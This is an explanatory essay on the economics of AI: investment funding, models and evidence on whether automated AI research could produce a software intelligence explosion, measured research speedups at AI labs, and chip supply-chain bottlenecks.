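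A 2024 reply to the writer Evgeny Morozov in Boston Review gives a simpler explanation that doesn't rely on Marx's theory of profit. In 1979 the American government let pension funds put more money into venture capital, which funds young companies. Venture capital grew from between $100 million and $200 million in the 1970s to $4 billion by the end of the 1980s. With so much money to invest, investors have since backed companies such as Uber through years of losses, and these companies have used the time to gain customers and political influence. On this account, AI is the latest thing these investors are putting their money into.

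These accounts explain the scale of the boom better than they predict its outcome, because cheap capital can fund both useless and very useful technologies. Timcke reports that Anthropic's valuation rose from $61.5 billion in March 2025 to about $965 billion in mid-2026, when its revenue was running at $47 billion a year. Investors who pay about twenty times annual revenue are betting on rapid growth, and revenue has been growing rapidly, reaching about $67 billion a year by the third quarter.

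New Left Review's *After AI* criticizes loans and circular deals in which suppliers fund their own customers. It cites a JP Morgan estimate that AI providers would need about $650 billion of annual revenue to earn a 10 percent return on their planned investment, equal to $35 a month from every active iPhone user. Anthropic's revenue alone is now roughly a tenth of that $650 billion. The essay's claim that business use was weak and perhaps slowing looks dated, although total AI revenue is still far below that level.

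The essay also explains how a crash could prevent the predicted growth in small trades. Earlier booms left behind railways and fiber-optic cables that lasted for decades, but AI chips wear out or become obsolete within years. If investors stopped replacing them, there might be less computing power for ordinary uses than there is now, and agents would cost more to run. The lender in the workshop example can afford only $14 of work per loan, so it would have no reason to lend if the cost of its agents doubled from $7.

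## Can more thinking replace more experiments?

A rapid AI takeoff would overtake most of the slower changes in offices and banks. Its likelihood depends largely on how easily thinking can replace experiments, which economists call the elasticity of substitution between the two. They can use a standard formula to turn a guess about this elasticity into a limit on the speed of research.

### From an elasticity to a speed limit

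The formula is:

Y = (αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here *Y* is the pace of software progress, *K* is the compute available for experiments, and *L* is the amount of thinking, whether people or AIs do it. All three equal 1 today. The weight *α* measures the importance of compute. At today's mix, 1 percent more compute raises the pace by *α* percent, and 1 percent more thinking raises it by 1 − *α* percent. The exponent *ρ* equals (*σ* − 1)/*σ*, where *σ* is the elasticity of substitution between thinking and compute. The exponent is negative when the two are complements and positive when they are substitutes. As *ρ* approaches 0, the formula approaches K^α × L^(1−α).

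The table shows how many times faster research would go than it does today if compute stays at 1 and both inputs have equal weight (*α* = 0.5).

| Thinking, compared with today | *ρ* = −0.4 (*σ* ≈ 0.71) | *ρ* = −0.2 (*σ* ≈ 0.83) | *ρ* = 0 (*σ* = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.38 | 1.40 | 1.41 |
| 10 times | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 1,000 times | 4.9 | 10.4 | 32 |
| 1,000,000 times | 5.6 | 24 | 1,000 |
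| Unlimited | 5.7 | 32 | No ceiling |

When *ρ* is negative, L^ρ shrinks toward zero as thinking grows, so the pace can never pass α^(1/ρ). Doubling thinking gives almost the same result in every column, so a lab that had only ever doubled its staff could hardly tell which column described it. With a million times as much thinking, the columns differ by a factor of nearly 180.

Even the lowest ceiling in the table allows fast progress. If software efficiency now doubles every six months, it would double about once a month at 5.7 times today's pace, and in under six days at 32 times. But ideas get harder to find, and a lab near its ceiling can't offset this by adding researchers, so progress would then slow.

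The ceilings also depend on *α*. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) puts compute's share of research spending at about two thirds. OpenAI's 2024 budget had $1 billion for research compute and $700 million for salaries, which makes compute's share 59 percent, and a fuller accounting gives about 75 percent. With *α* at two thirds, the ceilings fall from 5.7 and 32 to 2.8 and 7.6.

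### The comparison with factories

Epoch AI used this formula to argue against a software intelligence explosion. It had no good estimate of *σ* for AI research, so it used one from American manufacturing, where the economists Oberfield and Raval had estimated the elasticity between labor and capital at 0.7. Epoch AI concluded that with complements this strong, an explosion would die out before efficiency rose tenfold.

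Tom Davidson replied in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He couldn't tell how Epoch AI got from 0.7 to less than a tenfold gain, but he calculated that 0.7 implies a ceiling of about six times today's pace. He had heard that other economic estimates of *ρ* ranged from −1.2 to −0.15, which would put the ceiling between about 2 and about 100 times today's pace.

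Some of his objections apply to any use of such estimates. The estimates are hard to get right, and they usually come from cases where the ratio of labor to capital varied by about a factor of two, while a software explosion would multiply thinking by many orders of magnitude. They also tend to be higher over longer periods, which the economist Chad Jones has suggested is because firms need time to invent methods that suit a new mix of inputs. Davidson thinks fast AI researchers might reorganize their work in days or weeks instead of years. That seems optimistic, because finding the best new way of working may itself take experiments.

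He also argues that AI research differs from manufacturing. A factory that hires more people gets more of roughly the same labor, whereas a software explosion would also make the researchers smarter and faster. In a survey he cites, eight AI researchers guessed how much faster AI would progress if every median employee at a lab were as good as its best one. The median guess was six times, though eight guesses are not much evidence. A sixfold speedup is slightly above the ceiling for *ρ* = −0.4, so if the guess is right, either the manufacturing figure is wrong for AI research or the formula leaves out something important.

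Davidson chooses a higher *ρ* mainly because he finds low ceilings implausible. With unlimited brilliant researchers, a lab could improve every part of its software, design better experiments, run smaller ones, and stop the hopeless ones early. He thinks a ceiling below 10 is implausible and one below 30 somewhat so, and concludes that *ρ* is most likely between −0.2 and 0. The researchers in Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* listed many of the same ways to save compute, but thought that abundant AI labor might make progress only 2 to 20 times faster. They were very uncertain, and their figures aren't quite ceilings because they assume abundant labor rather than unlimited labor. Still, most of that range is below what Davidson considers plausible.

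His last objection is that the formula assumes research is limited by its weakest link. There may be several routes to better AI, such as better tools for existing models or ideas that small experiments can test, and a lab needs only one that uses little compute. This helps his case only if that route leads to superintelligence, and better tools might make a model much more useful without getting that far.

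Davidson gives a 10 to 40 percent chance that software alone will raise effective training compute (physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) at least 100,000-fold in less than a year, despite any shortage of compute. That is nearly seventeen doublings, much more than the three years of progress in one year that he and Houlden consider about 60 percent likely. He expects any compute shortage to matter mostly in the later stages, after the amount of thinking has grown perhaps 100,000-fold.

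### Two estimates from the same data

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to replace the manufacturing figure with one based on data from AI labs. They collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, covering headcount, wages, compute use and the price of compute.

The method infers *σ* from how labs respond to prices. When compute gets cheaper relative to wages, a lab that wants to keep its costs down will use more compute per employee, and the larger the increase, the higher the *σ*. If the price of a calculation halved relative to wages, the lab would use about six times as much compute per employee with a *σ* of 2.58, and the same amount with a *σ* of 0.

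Whitfill and Wu got opposite answers depending on how they measured the experimental input. When they used total research compute, they estimated *σ* at 2.58, which makes thinking and compute strong substitutes. They then reasoned that larger models need larger experiments, so they instead used the number of experiments a lab could run near the size of the largest models, and estimated *σ* at −0.10. Their model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0, at which extra thinking is useless without more experiments.

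The estimates diverge because the price of a calculation fell sharply while the price of a near-frontier experiment rose. As compute became cheaper relative to wages, labs bought so much more of it per employee that they appeared to be substituting it for people. But frontier models grew so quickly that an experiment near their size became more expensive relative to wages. Labs kept paying for these experiments, so they appeared unable to do without them.

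Whitfill and Wu worked out what each answer would mean for an explosion. They assume that software quality, *A*, improves at a rate proportional to A^φ × F^λ, where *F* is research effort, which they calculate from thinking and compute with the same formula as above. *φ* measures how existing software affects the search for improvements, and *λ*, which is at most 1, accounts for diminishing returns to parallel labor. Once AI can replace human researchers, and if compute is fixed, explosive growth requires the following:

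| Elasticity of substitution | Condition for an explosion |
|---|---|
| *σ* below 1 | *φ* > 1 |
| *σ* = 1 | *φ* + (1 − *α*)*λ* > 1 |
| *σ* above 1 | *φ* + *λ* > 1 |

If *σ* is below 1, research effort has a ceiling, so growth can keep accelerating only if better software makes further improvements much easier to find (*φ* above 1). But then even a fixed team of humans could cause an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible. If *σ* is above 1, the condition is that returns to research exceed 1. These conditions determine whether growth can accelerate without limit, but a lab with a *σ* slightly below 1 could still have a long and dramatic spurt before it neared its ceiling.

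In the middle case, where *σ* is exactly 1, only the share 1 − *α* of the returns counts, so if compute's share is two thirds, the returns to research have to be above 3. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates for three fields of AI are between about 1.2 and 1.9. They point out that dividing these by three puts them all below 1, though the top of their range for language models would still be slightly above 1. Eth and Davidson halve their own estimates, which is equivalent to giving compute a share of one half. People who agree on *σ* can therefore still reach different forecasts if they disagree about the share of spending that goes to compute.

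### Weak points in the estimates

Whitfill and Wu had no record of how much research compute each lab used, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI's 2024 spending. Epoch AI's breakdown of OpenAI's 2024 budget implies that the company spent about nine times as much on experiments and related work as on final training runs. The two ratios differ by a factor of 27, probably because much of what OpenAI called training was experimental.

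A constant error of this kind would cancel out of the estimates, but a change in the ratio over time would distort them. Whitfill and Wu warn that such a change could make their near-frontier estimate badly wrong, because a fixed ratio means that the number of near-frontier experiments never changes.

Assuming that research compute is always a third of training compute also weakens that estimate, because it puts training compute on both sides of the regression. This makes a close fit almost inevitable. It would also push *σ* toward 0 if, at a given level of training compute, a lab's headcount were unrelated to prices. Noisy wage data or slow hiring could produce a *σ* near 0 as easily as a real need for large experiments.

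The estimate of 2.58 is fragile too. It fell to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices differently, although they say that their checks gave qualitatively similar results. At 0.89, thinking and compute would be mild complements, with a ceiling of about 325 times today's pace if the two are weighted equally. The margin of error around 0.89 also includes values slightly above 1, where there is no ceiling.

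Both economists later co-wrote *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), which fairly calls their earlier findings inconclusive. The earlier study is more useful for showing which assumption matters than for its estimates of *σ*.

### Whether experiments get cheaper

Better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers and more experiments on models of a given ability. Doubling both doubles research effort, whatever the value of *σ*. An explosion would then require only that *φ* + *λ* > 1, even if thinking and experiments were strong complements. Davidson makes a version of this point, and it is probably the best reply to the manufacturing argument, which depends on one input staying fixed.

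The reply fails if useful experiments require better models as the frontier advances. A lab that uses its more efficient algorithm to train a better model then also needs better models for its experiments, so it can run no more of them than before. It could run more for a while if it held off on advancing the frontier and kept experimenting on models of today's ability, which would take less and less compute. It could then use everything it had learned to train a much better model. This would work only if lessons from the weaker models carried over. Josephson's group found that the improvements that help most at scale take the most compute to find and validate, which is a reason to doubt that the lessons would carry over.

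Davidson answers that the argument for needing near-frontier experiments "proves too much." Over the past decade, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so there was enough compute for fewer and fewer experiments close to that scale. If those experiments had been the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed, but it didn't.

This is good evidence against an extreme version of the claim, but weaker evidence against a moderate one. Individual labs greatly increased their spending, so a leading lab may not have run fewer large experiments even if the world as a whole did. The number of researchers also grew quickly. And some of the progress, such as the transformer, happened because training runs were growing, so it doesn't show what researchers could have done with fixed compute.

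In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) call the evidence on compute mixed. Their coauthors include Davidson, Eth, and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic. They think the limited data rule out a software explosion if experiments need proportionally more compute as training runs grow. But they don't know whether experiments need this, and they think researchers may get better at extrapolating from small experiments.

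Another model of research at constant compute, which doesn't use the substitution formula, assumes that software improves at a rate proportional to A^(e + m − d). Here *e* measures how much software improvements help by reducing the compute each experiment needs, *m* measures how much they help by making AI researchers more effective, and *d* measures how much harder new ideas become to find. Progress accelerates if *e* + *m* − *d* is above 1. If *e* and *d* are both 0.5, for example, that requires *m* to be above 1.

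This model follows improvements over time, whereas the substitution formula describes a single moment. But it doesn't avoid the original problem, because adding the exponents amounts to assuming that *σ* is 1, so the model has no ceiling. Nobody has measured *m*. A more complete model would use the substitution formula to combine thinking and experiments at each moment, and would need values for both *σ* and *m*. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) covers only the question of when AI thinking can replace human thinking, and leaves a full account of compute to future research.

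### AI researchers on a compute budget

Recent tests measure more directly how much compute good judgment can save. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave AI models and 24 human experts eight research problems, such as choosing training data or fine-tuning a model. Each attempt had 40 hours on a single H100 chip. The model or expert chose the experiments and interpreted the results, while the same separate AI agent wrote and ran the code in every attempt.

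Anthropic's Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with compute as the best human attempts (95 percent interval 1.15 to 4.37). The best humans needed about 7 percent of the compute that OpenAI's older o1 model used to reach the same results. So on problems of this size, good judgment can replace more than 90 percent of the compute that a poor experimenter would use.

Jaffe and Sherburn also tested whether the same model does better if it thinks more. They didn't let Opus 5.0 sit idle while its experiments ran unless it had already written at least 200,000 tokens. It began to predict results and to set conditions for stopping an experiment early. Its compute efficiency rose by a factor of 1.38 and total cost rose by 53 percent, but the interval for the efficiency gain, 0.86 to 2.18, includes 1, which would mean no improvement.

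A researcher who can predict a result doesn't need to run the experiment. A simple way to predict an experiment's score is to guess that it will equal the last one. On 1,173 experiments from these problems, the models had closed half the gap between the error of that guess and the minimum error that random variation allows. If the current trend continues, models would close 90 percent of the gap by about October 2030. That would save a lot of compute on familiar kinds of experiment, but the results hardest to predict may be the ones that matter most. None of the 540 submissions by AI models that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component new to the research literature.

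These problems are also unusually convenient to experiment on, because every experiment fits on one chip and a quick, reliable score shows whether an idea worked. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four of the problems, Opus 5.0's efficiency fell by about half, though with so few problems the drop could be due to chance. The test doesn't show whether good judgment can replace an experiment that needs thousands of chips.

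Some of the available savings come from cutting waste. *ComputeWise* (Pakhomov, Pakhomova and colleagues, 2026) found that AI agents spent only 52 percent of their chip time on work the answer needed. Another 22 percent went to unnecessary work, and the chips sat idle for the rest. A combination of instructions and ordinary scheduling code removed more than 80 percent of the extra time. But a lab can eliminate waste only once, and eliminating all of it would not quite double what these agents could do with their chips.

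Earlier in 2026, weaker agents were limited more by poor judgment than by a lack of compute, the opposite of the problem in the compute forecast. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), agents with much stronger chips wrote papers that scored no better with an automated reviewer, because they designed their experiments poorly. In *MLS-Bench* (2026), five agents divided a limited budget among experiments for training language models. The only one that improved its result used little of the budget, while another used a lot of it and still did worse. These results fit the idea that judgment and compute are complements, and suggest that compute will become the tighter limit as judgment improves.

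### An experiment that could settle it

The most direct test would be for a lab to randomly assign its research teams different amounts of labor and experimental compute and compare their progress. Cunningham and colleagues propose this, and Ho and Whitfill suggest randomizing compute budgets. This would be very expensive with human teams, so Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI labor instead. A still cheaper option would be for a lab to ask its managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

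The managers' answers would help show how important compute is today but reveal little about *σ*. In the worked example, doubling the thinking speeds up research by 38 percent when *ρ* is −0.4 and by 41 percent when *ρ* is 0, and no manager could guess accurately enough to tell these apart.

Larger changes would make the difference obvious. Suppose a lab cut a team's compute to a tenth and added AI researchers until the team was as productive as before. With equal weights, the team would need ten times as much thinking if *ρ* were 0, and about 80 times as much if *ρ* were −0.2. If *ρ* were −0.4, no amount of thinking would get the team above 57 percent of its original pace. This version is feasible because a lab can run 80 times as many copies of a model on a small project, whereas hiring 80 times as many people would be impractical.

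The lab would also have to find out whether small experiments are enough. It could give two groups the same total compute, but limit one of them to experiments below a thousandth of the size of a frontier training run, then test both groups' best ideas at full scale. If the restricted group's ideas worked about as well, Whitfill and Wu's near-frontier estimate would matter much less. If most of them failed, a lab with a million AI researchers would still have to wait for chips. Ho and Whitfill note that testing ideas at frontier scale takes as much compute as a frontier training run, so only a few organizations could do it.

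## Does AI-assisted research accelerate itself?

AI already does part of the research at the leading labs, so economists can study how much it speeds up the work today instead of relying entirely on guesses about fully automated research. A speedup alone doesn't show that a software intelligence explosion has begun, because a lab could double its pace with AI's help and then stay at that pace. Labs and outside evaluators published several measurements of the speedup in 2026, and two papers tried to estimate whether it could sustain itself.

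### Self-reports and usage records

Some of the largest estimates of how much AI increases productivity come from surveys. In March 2026, the median answer among Anthropic staff was that AI had multiplied their output by four. METR (2026) surveyed a wider group of technical workers, who typically said that AI made them three times as fast but their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. Speed can increase more than value because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. For example, an engineer might use AI to build a dashboard in an hour instead of three days, but the dashboard may not have been needed.

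It is unclear how much weight such answers deserve. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic staff survey and concluded that it provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its sample size, its framing, and the fact that people are bad at judging how much AI speeds up their own work.

Usage records don't depend on anyone's judgment, but they measure activity rather than progress. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, but adds that this almost certainly overstates the real gain. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that if researchers used to spend half their time on code and AI helped with nothing else, an eightfold increase in code would multiply their total output by the square root of eight, or about 2.8. Some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

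That result barely depends on whether coding and other research work are complements or substitutes. If they are strong complements, researchers shift their time from coding to other work, so the amount of code can rise eightfold only if coding is more than 20 times as fast. If they are substitutes, researchers code nearly all day, and a much smaller speedup produces the same amount of code. Kwa's central estimate is 2.5, because AI probably helps less with the code that matters most. If AI also writes nearly twice as many lines for the same job, the estimate falls to about 2.

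Research needs compute as well as staff, so overall progress speeds up by less than researchers' productivity rises. In the formula Kwa uses, researchers must be 3.5 times as productive to double the pace of progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates that they must be about five times as productive, and quotes Anthropic's estimate that doubling the pace would take roughly ten times the gain the company had observed. A true fourfold gain in productivity would have more than doubled the pace by Kwa's figures, but fallen far short of doubling it by Anthropic's.

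OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports similar data from another lab. By mid-August, its research organization was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Before June, agents had worked fewer total hours than people. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at public prices. Each researcher also ran more experiments, but the company's compute had grown too. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours still involved at least one human intervention. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind these measures and says compute may matter more as other bottlenecks ease.

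### Trials and METR's visit to Anthropic

A randomized trial can separate AI's effect from everything else that changes at the same time. In early 2025, METR let experienced open-source developers use AI on a randomly chosen subset of their tasks. Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 percent. The developers thought AI had sped them up by about 20 percent.

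METR (2026) later repeated the trial with newer tools. Developers from the original study took 18 percent less time with AI, and new recruits took 4 percent less, although both confidence intervals include zero. The true speedup may be much larger, because the study could require developers to work without AI, so the people and tasks that benefit most from it were the most likely to be missing. These trials predate the models researchers use now, and none took place inside a frontier lab.

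METR instead assessed Anthropic with a before-and-after comparison of scores on the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single score. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4.

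METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. It can't measure the share directly because there is no version of Anthropic without AI to compare against. Lorica reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the explanation, but a new training method could be part of it. According to Epoch AI, the best ECI scores began growing almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared. METR's baseline starts at about that point, so the recent speedup is in addition to the earlier one.

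Globaia's summary adds that AI mainly assists Anthropic's researchers and can't yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of training.

Anthropic had described the speedup more cautiously. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in August the company said publicly that AI was not yet speeding up its research "by a factor of 2." METR read the private version of the company's report and calculated that one of the report's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

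### How much a better model has to add

A doubled pace is compatible with a loop that can't sustain itself, because Anthropic's staff and compute were growing throughout. Cunningham and colleagues try to isolate the loop by following an improvement all the way around it. A more capable model adds to research effort, the extra effort raises algorithmic efficiency, and higher efficiency makes the next model more capable. Each link has an elasticity, which here means the percentage change in a result when its cause grows by 1 percent. Acceleration sustains itself if

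returns to research × elasticity of research effort to capability × elasticity of capability to algorithmic efficiency > 1

They put returns to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. For the last term, they use the historical relationship between training compute and ECI scores and assume that better algorithms help as much as more compute. On that basis, a 1 percent gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 ECI points, and a tenfold gain adds about 15.

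The remaining term is how much one more ECI point adds to research effort. They have almost no evidence for it, but they can calculate how large it would have to be for the loop to sustain itself. A 15 percent increase in research effort would be enough, because efficiency would also end up 15 percent higher, which adds about one more point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet this condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made its research 15 percent more productive.

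They estimate that the actual gain averaged 9 percent a point. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. Anthropic's staff later reported the fourfold gain. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and sixteen successive increases of 9 percent multiply output by about four.

This calculation is very rough, as Cunningham and colleagues say. The fourfold gain is self-reported, and they think it is very likely too high. The staff who reported it were also describing Mythos Preview, not Opus 4.8. The table shows how changing one assumption at a time affects the result, using figures from the Cunningham paper and Kwa's note.

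| Assumption | Gain per ECI point | Gain needed |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 9% | 15% |
| AI doubled staff output instead of quadrupling it | 4% | 15% |
| Staff output counts for 55 percent of research effort, and compute for the rest | 5% | 15% |
| The fourfold gain came entirely from the latest nine points | 15% | 15% |
| Algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year | 9% | 7% |
| Algorithmic efficiency grows 1.5-fold a year | 9% | 42% |

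Anson Ho estimated the tenfold rate for all software progress, and Gundlach and colleagues found the 1.5-fold rate for small models. At the tenfold rate, the loop would already be strong enough. But research inputs may also have grown faster than Cunningham and colleagues assume, which would raise the requirement again. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

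The 9 percent is also an average over a period in which AI went from nearly useless to very useful for research. Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to keep rising. This fits METR's assessment, in which METR attributes more of the speedup to AI now than in late 2025. A lab could measure the gain directly by randomly giving some teams the newest model and others the previous one, which would be easier than asking anyone to work without AI.

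A loop that falls short of the threshold still speeds up progress. At 9 percent, one extra point from a new data center leads to a little over half a point more through better research, which leads to another third of a point, and so on, for a total of a bit more than two points. The loop can therefore make progress much faster at a lab that keeps buying chips, though it would fade without new ones.

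The loop could also pass the threshold for a while and then weaken. AI helps most with work that is easy to check, such as speeding up the low-level programs that run on chips. If those programs already use half of a chip's capacity, perfecting them can at most double their efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues cite a METR test in which agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found the first improvements cheaply but made little further progress after spending a few thousand dollars per run, whereas spending on human labor kept producing improvements for longer.

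### Why capability and efficiency both matter

The usual models of an intelligence explosion assume that enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli objects that this implies enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. He instead divides research into tasks, some of which AI can't do at all. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do. Efficiency is how much of that work AI does per chip, and it improves when AI does the tasks better or with less compute.

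Improving efficiency alone lets AI finish its own tasks ever faster, but it must then wait for humans to finish theirs. If only capability improves, AI takes over more tasks, but the same chips have to cover all of them, so each task gets less computing power. An explosion requires both more tasks that AI can do and, in effect, more AI researchers to do them. Tadepalli shows that the slower of the two improvements determines the overall pace.

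He measures each as a return, comparable to *r* in Eth and Davidson's model. An explosion requires both returns to exceed 1. Efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year while research staff at the leading labs have grown about 2.4-fold, which gives an efficiency return of 1.07. Each doubling of cumulative research therefore slightly more than doubles the work AI can do on the same chips.

Tadepalli measures capability by METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that an AI completes with a 50 percent success rate. The horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes 46 percent of that growth to software. He estimates how research hours divide between short and long tasks, and finds that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 percent of the work that only humans could do before. This gives a capability return of 3.45. He ran 200,000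 simulations with different values for the uncertain inputs.

| | Baseline estimate | 95 percent interval | Simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Both at once | | | 49% |

Explosions occurred in 49 percent of the simulations, which used ranges Tadepalli chose to cover the published evidence. He warns against reading that figure as the probability of an explosion. He is more confident that efficiency is the likelier bottleneck, since its return was the lower of the two in 80 percent of the simulations. Explosions occurred in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth and in 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest.

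The capability estimate relies on only 15 tasks that take humans longer than four hours, but it has room for error. Even with the least favorable distribution of task lengths Tadepalli considers, the return would be about 1.4 if nothing else changed. The efficiency estimate has hardly any room for error. Half its weight comes from how quickly the cost of reaching a fixed score on a science test has fallen, and the rest comes from three studies of training. One is the MIT study by Gundlach and colleagues, from which Tadepalli takes only the gains that don't depend on scale. The efficiency return would be about 1.26 without that study and about 0.1 with that study alone.

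The model does not answer the compute objection, because the only compute it includes is the inference compute that runs AI researchers. It has no training runs, and the researchers never wait for an experiment. Someone could therefore accept every number in the model and still expect a million AI researchers to spend their time waiting for chips.

By his own figures, experimental compute could change the result. If it counts as a research input, total inputs have grown about 3.2-fold a year instead of 2.4-fold, which lowers the efficiency return to 0.8. On the other hand, Cunningham and colleagues suggest that past progress may have depended on scale because labs expected more chips every year and looked for methods that used them. A lab with a fixed supply might look for methods that work well in small training runs, and might find more of them than past progress suggests.

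### Dividing the work

Even with enough chips, a lab might struggle to keep all its AI researchers usefully busy. Standard models allow for diminishing returns to parallel labor, but they set no limit on how fast a large enough group could work. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) argues that there must be a limit. In his example, no number of today's engineers with today's tools could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over.

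Many AI experiments depend on the results of earlier ones, so they have to run in sequence. If a method needs five rounds of testing and each round takes a week, testing takes five weeks, however many researchers are available. More chips allow more of these sequences to run in parallel, but shortening each sequence requires faster chips or better methods.

The researchers also have to avoid duplicating each other's work and learn from each other's results. Some of this should be easier for AI than for people, because copies can share code and notes without years of training. Trammell expects a large one-time gain from this. But copies of one model tend to have the same blind spots. He suggests a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

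Labs can raise the ceiling by developing better ways to divide and combine work, such as Anthropic's agent teams. What happens after full automation depends on how fast those methods improve. If they improve as fast as the number of AI researchers grows, the standard models still hold. If they improve more slowly than that but faster than the technology itself, an explosion happens but takes longer. If they improve even more slowly, automation may raise the rate of progress once without making it accelerate indefinitely.

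Nobody has good data on whether AI-assisted research accelerates itself. The agents in the NanoGPT test quickly ran out of improvements, but the test can't show whether they coordinated badly or had already found the easy gains. Trammell proposes giving the same problem to larger and larger groups of agents for a fixed time to see when adding agents stops helping. Later rounds would use better coordination tools to see how much the tools change that limit.

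His point weakens forecasts based on returns to research alone, including Tadepalli's, because an efficiency return above 1 would no longer be enough for an explosion. He doesn't claim that an explosion is unlikely, though. AI could also speed up research in ways that don't depend on the number of copies, for example if each copy became better at choosing what to study.

### Whether the two papers conflict

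Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain itself, while about half of Tadepalli's simulations end in an explosion. These results are compatible because they describe different stages. The 9 percent estimate covers 2025 and early 2026, when people still did most of the research. Tadepalli's conditions determine what eventually happens as AI takes over nearly all of it, so the loop could be too weak now and still become self-sustaining in a few years.

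The papers also agree on returns to research, which matter most once AI does the research. In the simple model of full automation, 1 percent more efficiency provides 1 percent more research effort, so progress accelerates only if returns to research exceed 1. (At 9 percent per point, the same efficiency gain adds only a little over half a percent to research effort.) Cunningham and colleagues put returns at 1, and Tadepalli's efficiency return is 1.07. Both papers therefore put a fully automated lab almost exactly at the threshold, partly because they use some of the same data on algorithms and staff.

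Both estimates may also be too high, because labs had more chips every year while this progress was happening. Eth and Davidson halved their own estimate of returns to research for that reason, and halving either of these would put it well below 1. But Cunningham and colleagues use a tripling of efficiency that covers only basic training, and using Ho's tenfold rate for all software instead would roughly double their estimate. The two corrections are about the same size, so the true figure could easily be above or below 1.

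## How fast can computing power grow, and can it be scarce and cheap at once?

The chip supply matters even if most progress comes from software, because a loop that can't quite sustain itself still speeds up progress as long as new chips keep arriving. The digitalization forecast also depends on the chip supply, since ordinary firms run AI on the same kinds of chips as the labs.

### From the chip factory to the grid

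An AI chip starts as a design, often from Nvidia, Google or Amazon. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes the processors for nearly all AI chips, using machines that only ASML, a Dutch firm, can build. Three other companies make most of the high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor quickly. TSMC then joins the processor and memory in a step called advanced packaging. The finished chips go to a data center, which needs power equipment and a grid connection to run them. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) explains that production grows only as fast as the slowest step.

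The steps in expanding computing power take from weeks to years. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC makes the processor about 16 weeks before a chip ships and packages it about eight weeks before. A gigawatt data center takes about two years to build, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). Permits and grid connections can also take years, and a post in CFA UK's *Technology and Innovation Community* points out that money can't always speed them up. A new factory for advanced chips takes longest. You On AI's *The Semiconductor Chokepoint* estimates that building one takes roughly four to five years and costs roughly $20 billion to $40 billion.

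The long wait for new factories has mattered less than it might have, because AI uses only a small part of existing capacity. In 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips used about 12 percent of the world's advanced processor production, but over 90 percent of its advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI infers that packaging and memory were the main bottlenecks. TSMC expanded its packaging capacity from about 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to about 70,000 two years later. Memory was perhaps the tightest limit by late 2025. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis reports that memory prices rose sixfold in a year.

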